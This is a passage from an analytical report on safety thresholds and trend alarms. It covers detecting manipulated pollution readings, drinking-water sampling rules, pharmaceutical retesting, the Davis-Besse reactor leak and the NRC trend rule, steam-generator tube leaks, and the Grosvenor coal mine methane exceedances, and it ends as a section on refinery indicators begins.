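People rarely admit to altering readings, so economists look for evidence in the data. Without interference, a quantity such as air pollution should fall just below a threshold about as often as just above it, because nobody can control it precisely enough to keep it just below. If people shade readings down to get under the threshold, there will be too many just below it and too few just above. A bunching test checks for this by comparing the two counts. For instance, if pollution falls in a narrow band below the threshold on 100 days and in an equally narrow band above it on only 40, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Discarding readings also leaves a gap above the threshold, but doesn't add extra readings just below it. Unit 2's file contained no readings above the limit at all, so detecting the gap didn't require a statistical test.

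Ghanem and Zhang (2014), in *Effortless Perfection*, applied a test of this kind to daily air-quality data that 113 Chinese cities themselves reported for 2001 to 2010. A day counted as a "blue-sky day" if the pollution index was 100 or lower, and the central government considered these days when grading city officials. From 2006 to 2010, a city with automated monitoring earned no points for air quality if fewer than 30% of its days qualified and the full 20 points if more than 85% did, with points rising linearly in between. Within that range, each additional blue-sky day was worth about a tenth of a point.

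Ghanem and Zhang found a suspicious break at the threshold in about half the cities' readings of PM10 (particles less than 10 micrometres across), but none in readings of sulphur dioxide or nitrogen dioxide. This pattern fits manipulation well, because PM10 was usually the pollutant that kept a city from recording a blue-sky day. Ghanem and Zhang then compared pairs of similar cities under the same weather. Suspicious readings were more likely on days with little wind and good visibility, when pollution would not disperse but a low figure would look plausible.

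Ghanem and Zhang call this evidence only consistent with manipulation, because a city can also get under the threshold honestly, for example by closing factories for a few days. They argue that this might cause some bunching but not a sharp break, since officials cannot steer pollution to an exact value. That argument is convincing for city air but would be weaker for something an operator can adjust finely, such as the flow through a valve. The test also misses anyone who lowers every reading by the same proportion. In *A Censored Maximum Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Manipulation in China’s Air Pollution*, Ghanem, Shen and Zhang (2020) later estimated that manipulation accounted for between 4% and 16.8% of Beijing's reported blue-sky days, depending on the year.

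People can also avoid a breach by taking more measurements, without falsifying any of them. Under the US rule on coliforms, bacteria used as a sign of contamination in drinking water, most community water systems had to notify residents when 5% of a month's samples tested positive. A system with three positives in 40 samples is at 7.5%, but another 25 clean samples would bring it down to 4.6%. *Sampling Out* (Bennear, Jessoe and Olmstead, 2009) looked for this practice in monthly data from more than 500 Massachusetts water systems between 1993 and 2003. It found that systems took extra samples strategically, and that those most likely to avoid a violation this way were the most likely to do it. Without the extra samples, there would have been a significant number of additional violations.

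These studies do not give a general rate of distortion, since researchers tend to look where they already suspect it. But half of 113 cities is enough to suggest that distortion can become normal where people report their own readings, face a penalty at a sharp threshold and expect no independent check. One remedy is to change the penalty. EPA's *National Primary Drinking Water Regulations* (2013) abolished the monthly violation for multiple coliform detections. According to The Journalist's Resource, since 2016 a water system has not had to notify residents of coliforms found in regular sampling if it finds and fixes the problem and signs of faecal contamination stay below set levels. A result that was once a reportable breach now works more like an action level.

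### Rules for unwelcome results in medicine manufacturing

Makers of sterile medicines monitor their clean rooms for microbes, and Annex 1 of the European Union's guide to good manufacturing practice requires them to use two thresholds. The higher one, the "action limit", corresponds to what this report calls a limit. If a reading exceeds it, the manufacturer must investigate the cause, assess the affected products and take corrective action. The lower one, the "alert level", is what this report calls an action level. The manufacturer sets it from its own trend data, and a reading above it calls for scrutiny and follow-up but not necessarily corrective action. Manufacturers must also look for trends, including several alerts in a row. Staff have less reason to hide a reading that leads only to closer scrutiny than one that, as at Unit 2, starts a countdown to shutdown.

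Under the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on out-of-specification results, a laboratory first looks for a testing error when a medicine fails a test. If it finds one, it can replace the result, but it keeps the original data. If it finds none, it may retest, preferably with a different analyst. A written procedure must set the maximum number of retests in advance, and the laboratory may not change that number in response to the results. A pass on retest does not cancel the original failure, and whoever decides whether to release the batch must consider every result. The guidance rejects repeating a test until it passes and ignoring the failures, which it calls "testing into compliance".

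Keeping and averaging every result would usually reverse the outcome of the leak example. With a true leak of 1.3 gpm, nine attempts produce at least one pass 94% of the time, but their average is above the limit 96% of the time. The US guidance cautions against averaging when the product itself may vary, because good tablets do not make up for a bad one. This objection does not apply to repeated measurements of one steady leak.

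## Reactor coolant leaks: trend rules after Davis-Besse

Staff at Davis-Besse, a reactor in Ohio, kept their leak readings, which stayed within the same 1 gpm limit on unidentified leakage that applied at Three Mile Island. In March 2002 staff discovered that escaping coolant had corroded a hole through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The leak rate had been above its usual level for most of the previous three and a half years. In 2005 the NRC gave its inspectors a trend rule meant to catch such a rise earlier.

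### The corrosion and the leak rate

Reactor coolant contains boric acid because boron absorbs neutrons and helps control the nuclear reaction. When coolant escapes, the water boils off and leaves the acid behind. Dry crystals do little harm, but a hot, concentrated solution dissolves ordinary steel quickly. At Davis-Besse, coolant was leaking through a long crack in one of the 69 nozzles that pass through the reactor vessel's lid, or head.

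Staff found the damage partly by chance, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* of 2002. They were inspecting the nozzles because other plants had found cracks and the NRC had asked for checks. As a machine withdrew after repairing a cracked nozzle, the nozzle tipped sideways. Beside it was a cavity of 20 to 30 square inches that went through all 6.63 inches of steel. Only a thin stainless-steel lining still held back the coolant, and it was not designed to do so.

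The plant's owner, FirstEnergy, calculated that the damaged head would not have been expected to fail in the state they found it. But the NRC reported that the head could have broken open and caused a coolant leak that nobody could stop, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Davis-Besse Leaked Reactor Cooling Water, Again*.

The monthly average leak rate never reached the limit:

| Period | Unidentified leakage | What staff mainly blamed |
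|---|---|---|
| Before autumn 1998 | Normally below 0.1 gpm | Ordinary small leaks |
| September to December 1998 | Rose about tenfold | Safety valves |
| April 1999 | About 0.8 gpm | Safety valves |
| May 1999 to February 2002 | 0.1 to 0.3 gpm | Gaskets on the nozzle flanges |

The safety valves really were leaking. In October 1998 staff had altered the pipes behind them, so the steam no longer drained into a tank, where it had counted as identified leakage, but escaped into the air of the containment building. When leakage passed the plant's action level of 0.75 gpm in April 1999, staff shut the reactor down and repaired the valves. The repair removed the largest leak, but the remaining leakage was still three to five times the average for 1995 to 1998. It looked small only in comparison with that spring's figures.

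### Why the other signs did not lead to action

Boric acid also coated the coils of the air coolers in the containment building, and staff cleaned them 28 times between November 1998 and May 2001. Radiation monitors there draw air through filters to detect leaks. Staff had been replacing the filters once a month, but from late 1998 the filters often clogged within days. In May 1999 they began to collect a reddish-brown dust, which a laboratory identified as iron oxide, probably from a very small steam leak. Inspections of the head in 1996, 1998 and 2000 found more boric acid each time, and more of it was rust-coloured.

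Staff worked hard to manage these symptoms. They moved the monitors' air intakes, which reduced the clogging but probably also made the monitors worse at detecting leaks. They installed large air filters in the building. In November 1999 they obtained a licence change removing a six-hour shutdown requirement that applied when certain monitors were out of service. The engineer in charge of the air coolers opened the request for the next cleaning as soon as the last one ended. In 2000, crews removed the head-cleaning equipment after one day, although acid remained on the head, and put the head back on the vessel on schedule.

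In addition to the 1 gpm limit, the licence prohibited any leakage through the metal of the vessel or pipes. *Revise Reactor Coolant Leakage Requirements* (Technical Specifications Task Force, 2019) explains that this prohibition does not cover leakage past seals and gaskets. A reactor within its other leakage limits could therefore keep running if the water came from valves or gaskets, but had to shut down if it came from a cracked nozzle.

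By mid-1999, neither accepted explanation was adequate. Steam from the safety valves carries much less boron than the rest of the coolant, so it could not easily account for so much acid. Staff inspected the flanges during the 1999 shutdown and found no leaks, yet many staff still blamed the gaskets.

The NRC task force found that neither the licence nor the official guidance covered a clear rise in leakage that stayed below 1 gpm, and that nothing required a particular response to a leak alarm. But Davis-Besse had a leakage procedure with its own action levels. An internal safety group reviewed it in August 1999 and reported that staff had neglected it. The group's main concern was how staff had classified the leak rate and what they should have done in response. Little seems to have changed as a result, and the next search for leaks, in 2000, was less thorough than the one before.

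The NRC's inspectors had the same information. Five of their consecutive reports, covering February to September 1999, discussed the leakage. Regional staff later explained that they had not thought it a significant safety issue, because the leak rate was below the limit and the plant had plausible explanations. Congressional auditors at the GAO similarly concluded in *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) that the inspectors knew of the signs but did not recognise their importance.

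### The inspectors' trend rule

The task force made 51 recommendations, and senior managers endorsed all but two, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*. One of the 51 was to give inspectors action levels for unidentified leakage, with the NRC becoming more involved at each level. The NRC introduced the rule in January 2005, in *Change Notice 05-003*.

Once a month, the inspector calculates the mean and standard deviation of the plant's leak rate over the previous three months. The inspector then compares each daily reading in the following month with three thresholds. The responses below come from the fuller text in the NRC's *Plant Status* (2008), the guidance for inspectors stationed at reactors.

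| Level | Signal | What the inspector does |
|---|---|---|
| I | Nine readings in a row above the mean | Keeps monitoring the plant's actions; checks whether staff are watching other signs of leakage more closely |
| II | Two of three readings above the mean plus two standard deviations | Checks other evidence, such as humidity and radioactivity in the air; if it suggests a leak, reviews the plant's plan to find the source; talks to the regional branch chief |
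| III | One reading above the mean plus three standard deviations | If the rise continues for 24 hours and other evidence confirms a leak, raises it with the plant's operations managers; makes sure that regional directors know |

The region should also notify technical specialists at headquarters if the leak rate keeps rising for 72 hours after Level III is reached, other evidence confirms this, and the plant has not acted promptly.

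These action levels, as the NRC calls them, are trend alarms because they depend on the plant's recent readings. Only the NRC's response is fixed in advance. Inspectors must investigate, ask questions and inform their managers, but no level requires the plant to reduce power or shut down. False alarms therefore take little effort to handle, which matters because there would be many. Even with ideal daily readings, each reactor would have one every ten months, or more than a hundred a year across about a hundred US reactors.

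Under the 2005 version, inspectors were to use the highest value of the day if a plant tested several times. With three independent tests a day, the highest has a seven-in-eight chance of being above the mean of all tests, so there is a 30% chance that it will be above the mean nine days in a row even if nothing is wrong. The 2008 version uses the daily average instead.

Under that version, inspectors also enter negative leak rates as zero. This makes physical sense, but it makes false alarms more likely. Suppose the measured rate averages 0.02 gpm with a standard deviation of 0.05 gpm. Replacing the negative values with zero raises the mean to about 0.03 gpm and lowers the standard deviation to about 0.036 gpm. The Level III threshold then falls from 0.17 to 0.14 gpm, and about one reading in 110 crosses it by chance, instead of one in 741.

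The moving baseline is a more serious weakness, although it affects this rule less than a chart that uses only the three-sigma line. If leakage rises in a straight line, the standard deviation of the previous 90 days equals about 26 days of increase. Readings in the following month are 45 to 75 days of increase above the old mean, or 1.7 to 2.9 standard deviations. Without noise, they would trigger Levels I and II but fall just short of Level III, the only level at which the inspector must inform regional directors.

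### The rule applied to Davis-Besse

The rule would almost certainly have been triggered at Davis-Besse in autumn 1998, as the leak rate rose tenfold. The owner estimated that rapid corrosion began around that spring, so a search of the head in autumn could have prevented most of the damage. But the inspectors already knew about the leak and were asking about it. The rule would mainly have added a duty to tell senior regional managers, who knew much less. They would probably have heard that the safety valves were to blame, which was largely true at the time.

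After the repair in May 1999, the NRC's rule would have stopped signalling. The three-month mean would at first have included that spring's high readings, so a new reading of 0.2 gpm would have been far below it. By the autumn, 0.2 gpm would have been normal. A second chart with its baseline fixed at the 1995 to 1998 average would have kept signalling during what was probably the best opportunity to find the crack, when the valves no longer explained the leak and rust was collecting on the filters.

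The leak rate rose again, by 0.10 to 0.15 gpm, from October 2001. FirstEnergy's investigation, sent to the NRC in *Confirmatory Action Letter Response* (Bergendahl, 2002), suggested that the crack might have been changing then. Daily readings varied by 0.05 to 0.1 gpm. If that range is taken as the standard deviation, the rule would have detected a sudden rise of this size within about two weeks. By then the NRC was pressing the plant to inspect its nozzles, and the plant shut down for the inspection in February 2002. An alarm in October could have brought the shutdown forward by four months at most. At FirstEnergy's upper estimate of 4 inches of corrosion a year, that would have prevented little more than an inch of corrosion.

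The nozzle had also been leaking long before the total leak rate could reveal it. Over a fuel cycle of about two years, a leak of 0.00001 gpm leaves about 10 cubic inches of boric acid, which is easy to see on a clean head. But even a reactor with little leakage has up to 0.03 gpm from unidentified sources, three thousand times as much. Bergendahl's investigators therefore called the leak rate "at best a late-term indicator" of a leaking nozzle. It could give early warning of a burst head, but the licence allowed no leakage through a nozzle, and as an indicator of that licence breach it was years late.

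Reporting the leak rate as a percentage of the limit would have made the problem harder to see. The NRC's *Reactor Coolant System Leakage* defines such an indicator, which takes the highest leakage in each quarter as a percentage of what the licence allows. A rate of 0.2 gpm is reported as 20%, whether the plant normally leaks 0.2 gpm or 0.02 gpm. The indicator also covers leakage through the metal of the vessel and pipes, but the limit there is zero, so a percentage can't be calculated.

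### Plants that acted below the limit

Some plants had effective trend procedures before the NRC had its rule. *Review of Nuclear Power Reactor Coolant System Leakage Events and Leak Detection* (Chokshi, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2005) describes a reactor where unidentified leakage rose from 0.1 to 0.3 gpm over four days. The limit was 1 gpm, but the plant's procedures called for a shutdown from full power to find the source. Staff first suspected a fitting, but it was sound, and they then found a crack in a weld above the reactor head. Because the procedure made them look for the source, they kept searching after their first guess proved wrong, whereas staff at Davis-Besse had repeatedly stopped at their first guess.

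Chokshi and colleagues write that "in many cases" plants acted on trends before their licences required it. This is the best evidence that trend alarms on coolant leaks can lead to early repairs, though a single detailed example does not show how often they do. It is also harder to attribute a particular repair to the NRC's rule than to a procedure that shuts the plant down.

The total number of leaks is little help in judging the rule. In the database that Chokshi and colleagues compiled from US reports, the yearly count fell from 48 in 1985 to 14 in 2003, before the rule existed. A good alarm might also raise the count, because plants would find small leaks they would otherwise miss. The leak rate at which plants find a crack would be a more useful measure.

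More than half of the leaks in the database were first spotted by eye. Measuring the system's water balance found about a tenth, and monitoring the sump where leaks collect found another tenth. Davis-Besse had another leak in 2016, which workers found when they saw boric acid on a pipe during a refuelling inspection.

Plants would still need such inspections even with better statistics. Chokshi and colleagues cite calculations that a leak of 0.01 to 0.1 gpm can cause rapid corrosion. A leak that small is probably at or below the limit of what sump monitors can resolve. A nozzle could be close to breaking off while leaking less than 1 gpm. Chokshi and colleagues suggest placing detectors near vulnerable parts, where they could pick up a leak too small to notice in the plant's total leakage.

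NRC inspectors still follow leak trends. The agency's *Plant Status* (2026), in force since 1 July, tells them to check that plants track unidentified leakage and compare it with other signs, such as humidity and radioactivity. If they notice "heightened leakage trends", they should make sure the plant is looking for the source and isolating or reducing the leak. The instructions for these checks leave the inspector to judge what counts as heightened.

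### Leaks through steam-generator tubes

Coolant can also leak through the thin tubes of the steam generators, where it heats a separate circuit of water to make steam. If a tube ruptures, radioactive coolant pours into a circuit that leads outside the containment building. Tube leaks are much easier to measure than leaks into the building's air, because the coolant's radioactivity shows up in water and steam that should be almost free of it. Engineers therefore measure them in gallons per day (gpd). The 1 gpm limit on unidentified leakage equals 1,440 gpd.

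EPRI's *PWR Primary-to-Secondary Leak Guidelines* (1994), a draft from the US power industry's research institute, set out responses that depended on both the size of a leak and how fast it was growing:

| Leak through the tubes | Main response |
|---|---|
| Up to 5 gpd | Routine sampling |
| 5 to 30 gpd | Sample more often; lower the alarm settings on radiation monitors; give repairs to monitors top priority |
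| 30 to 150 gpd, growing by less than 60 gpd in an hour | Read the monitors every 15 minutes until the leak is stable |
| More than 150 gpd in any one steam generator | Hot standby within 6 hours |
| Growth of 60 gpd or more within an hour | Hot standby in about 1 hour |

The rule on leak growth came from earlier accidents. In two ruptures caused by metal fatigue, the leak grew exponentially and the tube failed within an hour of the growth reaching about 60 gallons per day (gpd) per hour. Operators at the Maine Yankee plant had begun a slow shutdown at about 60 gpd and a rapid one at about 250 gpd, before their procedures required either, and the draft turned this kind of judgement into a general rule.

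It was a much stronger commitment than the one the NRC later gave its inspectors. Operators needed a second monitor to show the same trend, but they were not to wait for laboratory results. Once the second monitor confirmed the trend, they were to start the shutdown before notifying management. This left less opportunity for the kind of discussion that went on for years at Davis-Besse.

The lead time was still very short. If a tube may fail within an hour of the alarm and the shutdown takes about an hour, any delay in confirming the trend could let the tube fail before the shutdown is complete. EPRI therefore expected the rule to reduce either the chance of a rupture or its consequences. The draft also reports that its action levels would have started a shutdown before some of the past ruptures. This result is encouraging but a weak test, because the choice of growth threshold was based partly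 on past ruptures.

The 150 gpd value has since become legally binding at some plants. The NRC licence conditions for Robinson Unit 2, in South Carolina, limit leakage through any one steam generator to that amount. If leakage exceeds the limit, staff face the same shutdown deadlines as for the 1 gpm limit at Three Mile Island. Under the NRC's 2026 guidance, inspectors report any tube leak above 3 gpd to headquarters.

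### Indian Point 2 and the record of ruptures

A tube ruptured at Indian Point 2, in New York state, on 15 February 2000. An inspection in 1997 had missed the crack, which was at a tight bend in the tube. Before the rupture, the tube had leaked only a few gallons a day. On the 1994 scale, that called for routine sampling or at most somewhat closer monitoring. The leak showed that the tube was damaged, but its size gave little idea of how close the tube was to failing. A lower threshold might have caught the damage before the rupture, but other plants would also have had to shut down for leaks that would have stayed small.

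By the usual count, US reactors had eight tube ruptures between 1975 and 1993 and have had only one since, at Indian Point 2. The earlier rate would have produced about 13 in the three decades after 1993, so the fall is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The action levels probably deserve only a modest share of the credit. Over the same decades, most plants replaced their steam generators with ones whose tubes resist cracking better, and inspectors got better at finding cracks during shutdowns. Both changes prevent leaks from starting, whereas an action level can help only after a tube has begun to leak, and only if the leak grows slowly enough for operators to respond. No group of plants adopted the new leak rules while keeping the old tubes and inspections, so the record of ruptures cannot separate these effects. Better evidence would come from examining the tubes after each shutdown prompted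 by a growing leak and testing how much more pressure they could have taken.

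## Methane at the Grosvenor coal mine: repeated warnings without a change in production

Leakage at Davis-Besse never reached its limit, but at Grosvenor, an underground coal mine in Queensland, Australia, staff reported 27 methane readings above the limit between July 2019 and April 2020. They investigated each one and usually traced it to the mine producing more gas than it could drain. Managers did not cut production to match the drainage capacity. On 6 May 2020, methane exploded underground and seriously burned five workers.

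The state government set up the Queensland Coal Mining Board of Inquiry two weeks later. Its two members were a retired judge and a former chief inspector of mines (*About the Board*). The Board's *Part I Report* (2020) says that many potential witnesses to the events at Grosvenor claimed privilege against self-incrimination. However, the mine's own incident reports record in detail what its staff knew, and the Board's *Part II Report* (2021) goes through them one by one.

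### Methane levels and automatic cut-offs

Grosvenor is a longwall mine, where a machine called a shearer moves back and forth cutting a face of coal under a row of about 150 hydraulic roof supports. As the supports move forward, the roof behind them collapses, leaving a rubble-filled space called the goaf. Methane from the seams above and below collects there. Wells drilled from the surface remove some of this gas. Fans draw air along the face to dilute the rest and carry it into a return tunnel, where sensors measure it.

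Methane explodes if something ignites it at a concentration of 5% to 15% in air. In Queensland, a reading of 2.5% or more was a "high potential incident", which the mine had to report to an inspector. This limit was half the lowest explosive concentration, and the Part I report found Queensland's methane limits less conservative than those of neighbouring New South Wales. Grosvenor also had action levels below 2.5%. In July 2019 they worked roughly like this:

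| Methane in the return tunnel | Consequence |
|---|---|
| About 1.9% (the setting varied) | The shearer stops before it reaches the far end of the face |
| 2.2% | The shearer stops wherever it is |
| 2.5% | The power to the shearer cuts out; the mine must report the reading |

On 2 July the shearer stopped at 12:03 pm because methane was above 1.9%. Methane stayed above that level for about two hours, then dipped to 1.87%, and cutting resumed at 2:17. Seven minutes later the reading reached 2.2% and the shearer stopped again. Methane kept rising, and at 2:35 a sensor further down the tunnel reached 2.5%.

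The last automatic stop therefore came 11 minutes before methane reached the limit, compared with one minute on 3 July and 22 minutes on 6 April 2020. Stopping the shearer prevents it from releasing more gas from the face, and cutting the power makes a spark less likely, but neither removes the gas already in the goaf. The mine's investigators partly attributed the 2 July reading to the 158,000 tonnes of coal cut in the previous week, and an alarm minutes before the limit comes too late to reduce that production.

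### Trigger action response plans

Australian mines write many of their pre-committed responses as trigger action response plans, or TARPs. A TARP is a table that divides readings into a normal range and several levels of concern. It lists what people must do at each level, usually with the job title of the person responsible. The 2.2% stop on 3 July came from a TARP.

Grosvenor had another TARP for coal that heats up by itself, which can ignite methane. One of its triggers was ethylene, a gas that the mine's coal begins to release at about 90°C. In paraphrase, the ethylene entries for the return tunnel were:

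| Level | Ethylene | Carbon monoxide | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 to 3 parts per million | 42 to 53 litres a minute | Take air samples every four hours, among other steps |
| 3 | 3 parts per million or more | 53 litres a minute or more | Evacuate |

A TARP can fail to prompt action if its thresholds are badly set. An expert witness pointed out that, because the evacuation trigger required high readings of both ethylene and carbon monoxide, even a very high ethylene reading would not prompt an evacuation if carbon monoxide was at 52 litres a minute. The Board also found that the trigger for another sign of heating, the ratio of carbon monoxide to carbon dioxide, seemed to be ten times too high, at 0.2 instead of 0.02. When coal ignited at the mine on 8 June 2020, a month after the explosion, the ratio had been above 0.02 for about four days but never reached 0.2.

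Mines set these thresholds partly from readings on earlier longwalls. The same witness called this method "slightly flawed", because it does not show how far normal readings are from dangerous ones. If the earlier longwalls had been heating too, their readings would make heating look normal.

### How the mine handled each exceedance

The 27 exceedances came from two longwalls, the third and fourth that Grosvenor mined. The third had 13 between 2 July and 7 November 2019, ten of them in July. The fourth began producing on 9 March 2020 and had 14 between 18 March and 21 April.

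Each exceedance went through much the same procedure:

1. The shift supervisor filled in an incident form and rated how serious the outcome was and could have been.
2. A manager told a state inspector and a union safety representative, usually on the same day, and the mine sent the inspectorate a short written notice.
3. Staff investigated the immediate and underlying causes and listed actions to prevent a repeat.
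4. About a month after the incident, the mine sent the inspectorate a second form with the causes and planned actions.

The inspectorate did not receive the internal investigation reports. Staff wrote 14 reports on the 27 exceedances, sometimes covering several in one. The Board found most of the investigations robust and frank. The immediate causes varied widely and included a roof fall, low air pressure, a blocked drainage well, an electrician's calibration and a leaking ventilation screen. But staff repeatedly wrote in the 2019 reports that the drainage system could not keep up with the rate of production. The Board also found that production had exceeded what the drainage system could handle in 19 of the 27 cases. It blamed most of the others on unexpectedly high gas emissions and too little drainage before mining began.

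The weak part of the procedure was the list of actions. For nine of the ten exceedances in July 2019, the mine told the inspectorate that it would "develop a plan to increase goaf drainage capacity" so that it could meet its production targets. On 24 July, one supervisor explained that an incident was not under control because "incidents keep occurring". Staff finished the plan on 27 August, and in September the mine's tracking system recorded the actions from the 2 July incident as complete. That was accurate, because the action was only to develop a plan, but some of the equipment in the plan was not due until December or the following March.

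The severity ratings also kept the exceedances from getting much attention. Supervisors mostly rated the potential consequences as "insignificant", "minor" or "moderate". On 21 April 2020 a sensor at the end of the face read just over 5% methane, which is within the explosive range, and someone lowered that incident's rating from moderate to minor. Anglo American, the mine's owner, also separated high potential incidents that could plausibly kill or permanently disable someone from those it reported because the law required it. It treated the second class as less serious, and methane exceedances typically went there.

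### Production on the fourth longwall

Managers knew before the fourth longwall started that gas would be a problem. Advisers had recommended draining gas from a seam above the one being mined, but an attempt failed. Managers then planned wells to capture that seam's gas during mining, but abandoned the plan, partly because the wells would not be ready by the time production started. They doubled the number of ordinary goaf wells, but emissions were still higher than predicted.

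The Board calculated that the drainage system could handle the gas from mining about 10,000 tonnes of coal a day. Each tonne mined released around 25 cubic metres of gas, so the system's capacity was about 250,000 cubic metres a day. In the week of 20 April the mine averaged nearly 22,600 tonnes a day, which at the same rate would release about 565,000 cubic metres of gas a day.

| Week beginning (2020) | Planned tonnes | Actual tonnes | Reported exceedances |
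|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 57,571 | 48,400 | 0 |
| 16 March | 116,751 | 147,819 | 6 |
| 23 March | 104,954 | 90,826 | 1 |
| 30 March | 103,623 | 126,820 | 1 |
| 6 April | 98,884 | 130,866 | 2 |
| 13 April | 103,673 | 51,690 | 0 |
| 20 April | 107,902 | 158,151 | 4 |
| 27 April | 109,103 | 105,343 | 0 |

Thirteen of the 14 exceedances came in the four weeks when production was above 120,000 tonnes. The other came early on the Monday after one of those weeks. The record covers only eight weeks, and the exceedances were not independent, since five in March involved trouble with the same drainage well. But high methane stops the shearer, which tends to lower production in gassy weeks, so the true effect of production on methane is probably stronger than it appears in the table.

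Anglo American called the conclusion that it should have cut production to avoid exceedances "inaccurate, unwarranted" and unsupported by the evidence. Tyler Mitchelson, the chief executive of its Australian coal business, testified that the company had lowered budgeted production for the fourth longwall to 100,000 tonnes a week so that the mine would not exceed its capacity to manage gas and unstable rock. The company added that actual production averaged about 92,000 tonnes a week, compared with about 123,000 on the same stretch of the previous longwall.

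The lower budget was a concession, but it was still well above 70,000 tonnes, and the company acknowledged that it was not a cap. The Board also rejected the average of 92,000 tonnes because it included a first week with no coal production. From 16 March the average was about 112,000 tonnes. An average was also a poor safeguard because the mine followed slow weeks with very fast ones, and the drainage system had to handle the gas as it was released. Mitchelson agreed that slowing production was an option and said he would have expected senior managers to propose it. The Board found no such proposal in the mine's responses to the exceedances.

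### How the inspectorate responded

Inspectors had known about Grosvenor's gas problems for years. In December 2016 they discovered at least three exceedances that the mine had not reported. The second longwall had 32 exceedances in its first five months, 60% of all exceedances in Queensland's longwall return tunnels. Inspectors spent days at the mine discussing gas drainage. An inspector was at the mine on the day of the July 2019 exceedance described above and suggested a slower way of cutting. The mine stopped the longwall for 36 hours to review its methods.

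The response to the fourth longwall was weaker. The regional inspector, Stephen Smith, learned on 20 March 2020 that the mine had had five exceedances in little more than 48 hours. He was not especially worried, because he thought they all came from one faulty drainage unit and the mine planned to install a second. He took no action over the next few exceedances, in April, because each again seemed to have a satisfactory explanation. He later told the Board that "they weren't under control, but the reasons they were not under control were explained".

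Exceedances had fallen from ten in July 2019 to one each in August, October and November, which he took, with some reason, as a sign that the mine could manage methane. But he also knew that the third longwall had exceedances before July, and the fourth had different gas and drainage conditions. Inspectors had heard in October 2019 that the fourth longwall would be gassy.

The mine also did not tell inspectors that it had abandoned the planned wells, and it failed to report four more methane readings above 2.5% between 21 and 23 April. Smith said that if he had known about the two on 21 April, he would have called the mine and might have brought forward a visit planned for mid-May. The Board concluded that the inspectorate should have been more proactive even with incomplete information. Smith did not know of anyone at the inspectorate who had reviewed the forms for the March exceedances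 as a set, and he agreed that someone should have.

### No response to the number of exceedances

Investigating each exceedance separately made some sense, because a blocked well and a leaking screen need different repairs. But the repairs did not add drainage capacity, and the procedure did not require a decision about production when the exceedances continued. The Part I report found that Anglo American's written standards did not expressly require staff to investigate repeated incidents more thoroughly or report them to more senior people, although managers might do so in practice.

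The mine did sometimes respond to a series of exceedances. It formed incident teams, doubled the number of goaf wells and, after an exceedance in October 2019, lowered one of the shearer's stop settings from 1.9% to 1.6% methane. However, the team that met in July 2019 was meant to reduce methane enough for "consistent longwall production in line with forecast", so it had little scope to question the forecast itself.

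Even a simple rule based on counting exceedances would have required a review of the mine's gas drainage before the explosion. Under one such rule, a third exceedance within 30 days would automatically limit production to what the drains could handle, until an independent engineer confirmed that they could handle more. The limit would have come into force on 11 July 2019 and again on 20 March 2020, 47 days before the explosion. Such a rule is easy to devise in hindsight, but this one would rarely be triggered by chance. In a mine that averaged three exceedances a year, occurring independently and at random, it would be triggered about once in 13 years. Refineries already count comparable events to track how well their controls work.

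The count of exceedances would have been less useful in the last fortnight, when it suggested an improvement even though the mine was still struggling with gas. The mine reported no exceedances after 21 April, and the last unreported one was on 23 April. Yet between 25 April and 1 May, high methane delayed mining for a total of 64 hours, or 38% of the week. A stricter cut-off probably explains part of this difference. Since February the law had required a sensor near the face to cut the power when methane rose above 2%, but the mine connected its sensor only after the inspectorate ordered it to on 9 April. The new setting would have caused more stoppages and may also have kept some readings below 2.5%.

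### The last days before the explosion

On 1 May the mine's most senior manager, Trent Griffiths, wrote that methane was "almost to the point of bordering on being unmanageable". The commercial manager asked whether they should mine coal for 12 hours and then stop for 12 hours to drain gas, partly because the company already had 300,000 tonnes in stock. Griffiths called this an "excellent question". The next day he ordered immediate extra drainage "to allow us to keep cutting". The Board found no sign that anyone pursued the commercial manager's question before the explosion.

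Draining methane can increase the risk of fire. Wells that draw methane out of the goaf also pull in air, and the oxygen allows the broken coal to heat up. On 3 May the ventilation officer warned that oxygen and carbon monoxide in the wells needed monitoring. The mine had not yet assessed how its extra drainage affected the risk of fire, and the assessment was not due until 31 May.

The Board concluded that coal that was heating up probably ignited methane in the goaf on the afternoon of 6 May. About 15 seconds later, a second explosion sent flames along the face. Its likely cause was coal heated by a resin that workers had injected three days earlier to strengthen the roof. Methane readings on the face and in the return tunnel had been steady at less than 1% until then.

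The exceedances were therefore good evidence that the drainage system was overloaded, but they could not show when or where gas would ignite. It is also uncertain whether lower production would have prevented this explosion. With less gas to remove, the mine could have used less suction and drawn less oxygen into the goaf. But a face that advances slowly gives the coal behind it more time to heat, and the Board thought the stoppages in early May had added to the risk of heating. The case for slowing production from March, when the overload became clear, is much stronger than the case for a sudden stop in May.

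### Changes since the explosion

Some of Anglo American's changes began during the inquiry. According to the Part I report, its heads of operations and general managers now receive a daily email listing every legally reportable high potential incident from the previous seven days. The list makes a cluster of incidents easier to notice, but receiving it does not oblige anyone to act. Claims Journal's *Anglo American Exposed Coal Miners to Excessive Risk, Inquiry Finds* (2021) reported that the company was also updating how it managed operations and speeding up automation and remote working to take people out of dangerous areas. This would reduce the number of people hurt in an explosion, but automation does not by itself match production to methane drainage. Another underground fire broke out at Grosvenor in June 2024.

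The Board recommended that mines regularly adjust production to their gas drainage capacity and that companies escalate repeated incidents. It also recommended that Queensland legally require each mine to define its critical controls, the safeguards that matter most for preventing a disaster, and set performance criteria for them. Mines would have to check these controls every month and notify the regulator if one fell short. At Grosvenor, investigators had decided after every exceedance on the fourth longwall that no critical control had failed, because they did not count gas drainage as one. If the proposed law had covered drainage, the mine might have had to report that its drains were overloaded even in a week when methane stayed below 2.5%.

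## Refineries and chemical plants: counting excursions and near misses

US refineries and petrochemical plants sort safety events into four tiers, from serious releases of hazardous material down to overdue inspections. The tiers are based on the assumption that small events, like the methane exceedances at Grosvenor, can warn of large ones. They come from *Recommended Practice 754*, a standard that the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, wrote after the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery. Managers there had mainly watched the injury rate.

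### What managers watched at Texas City

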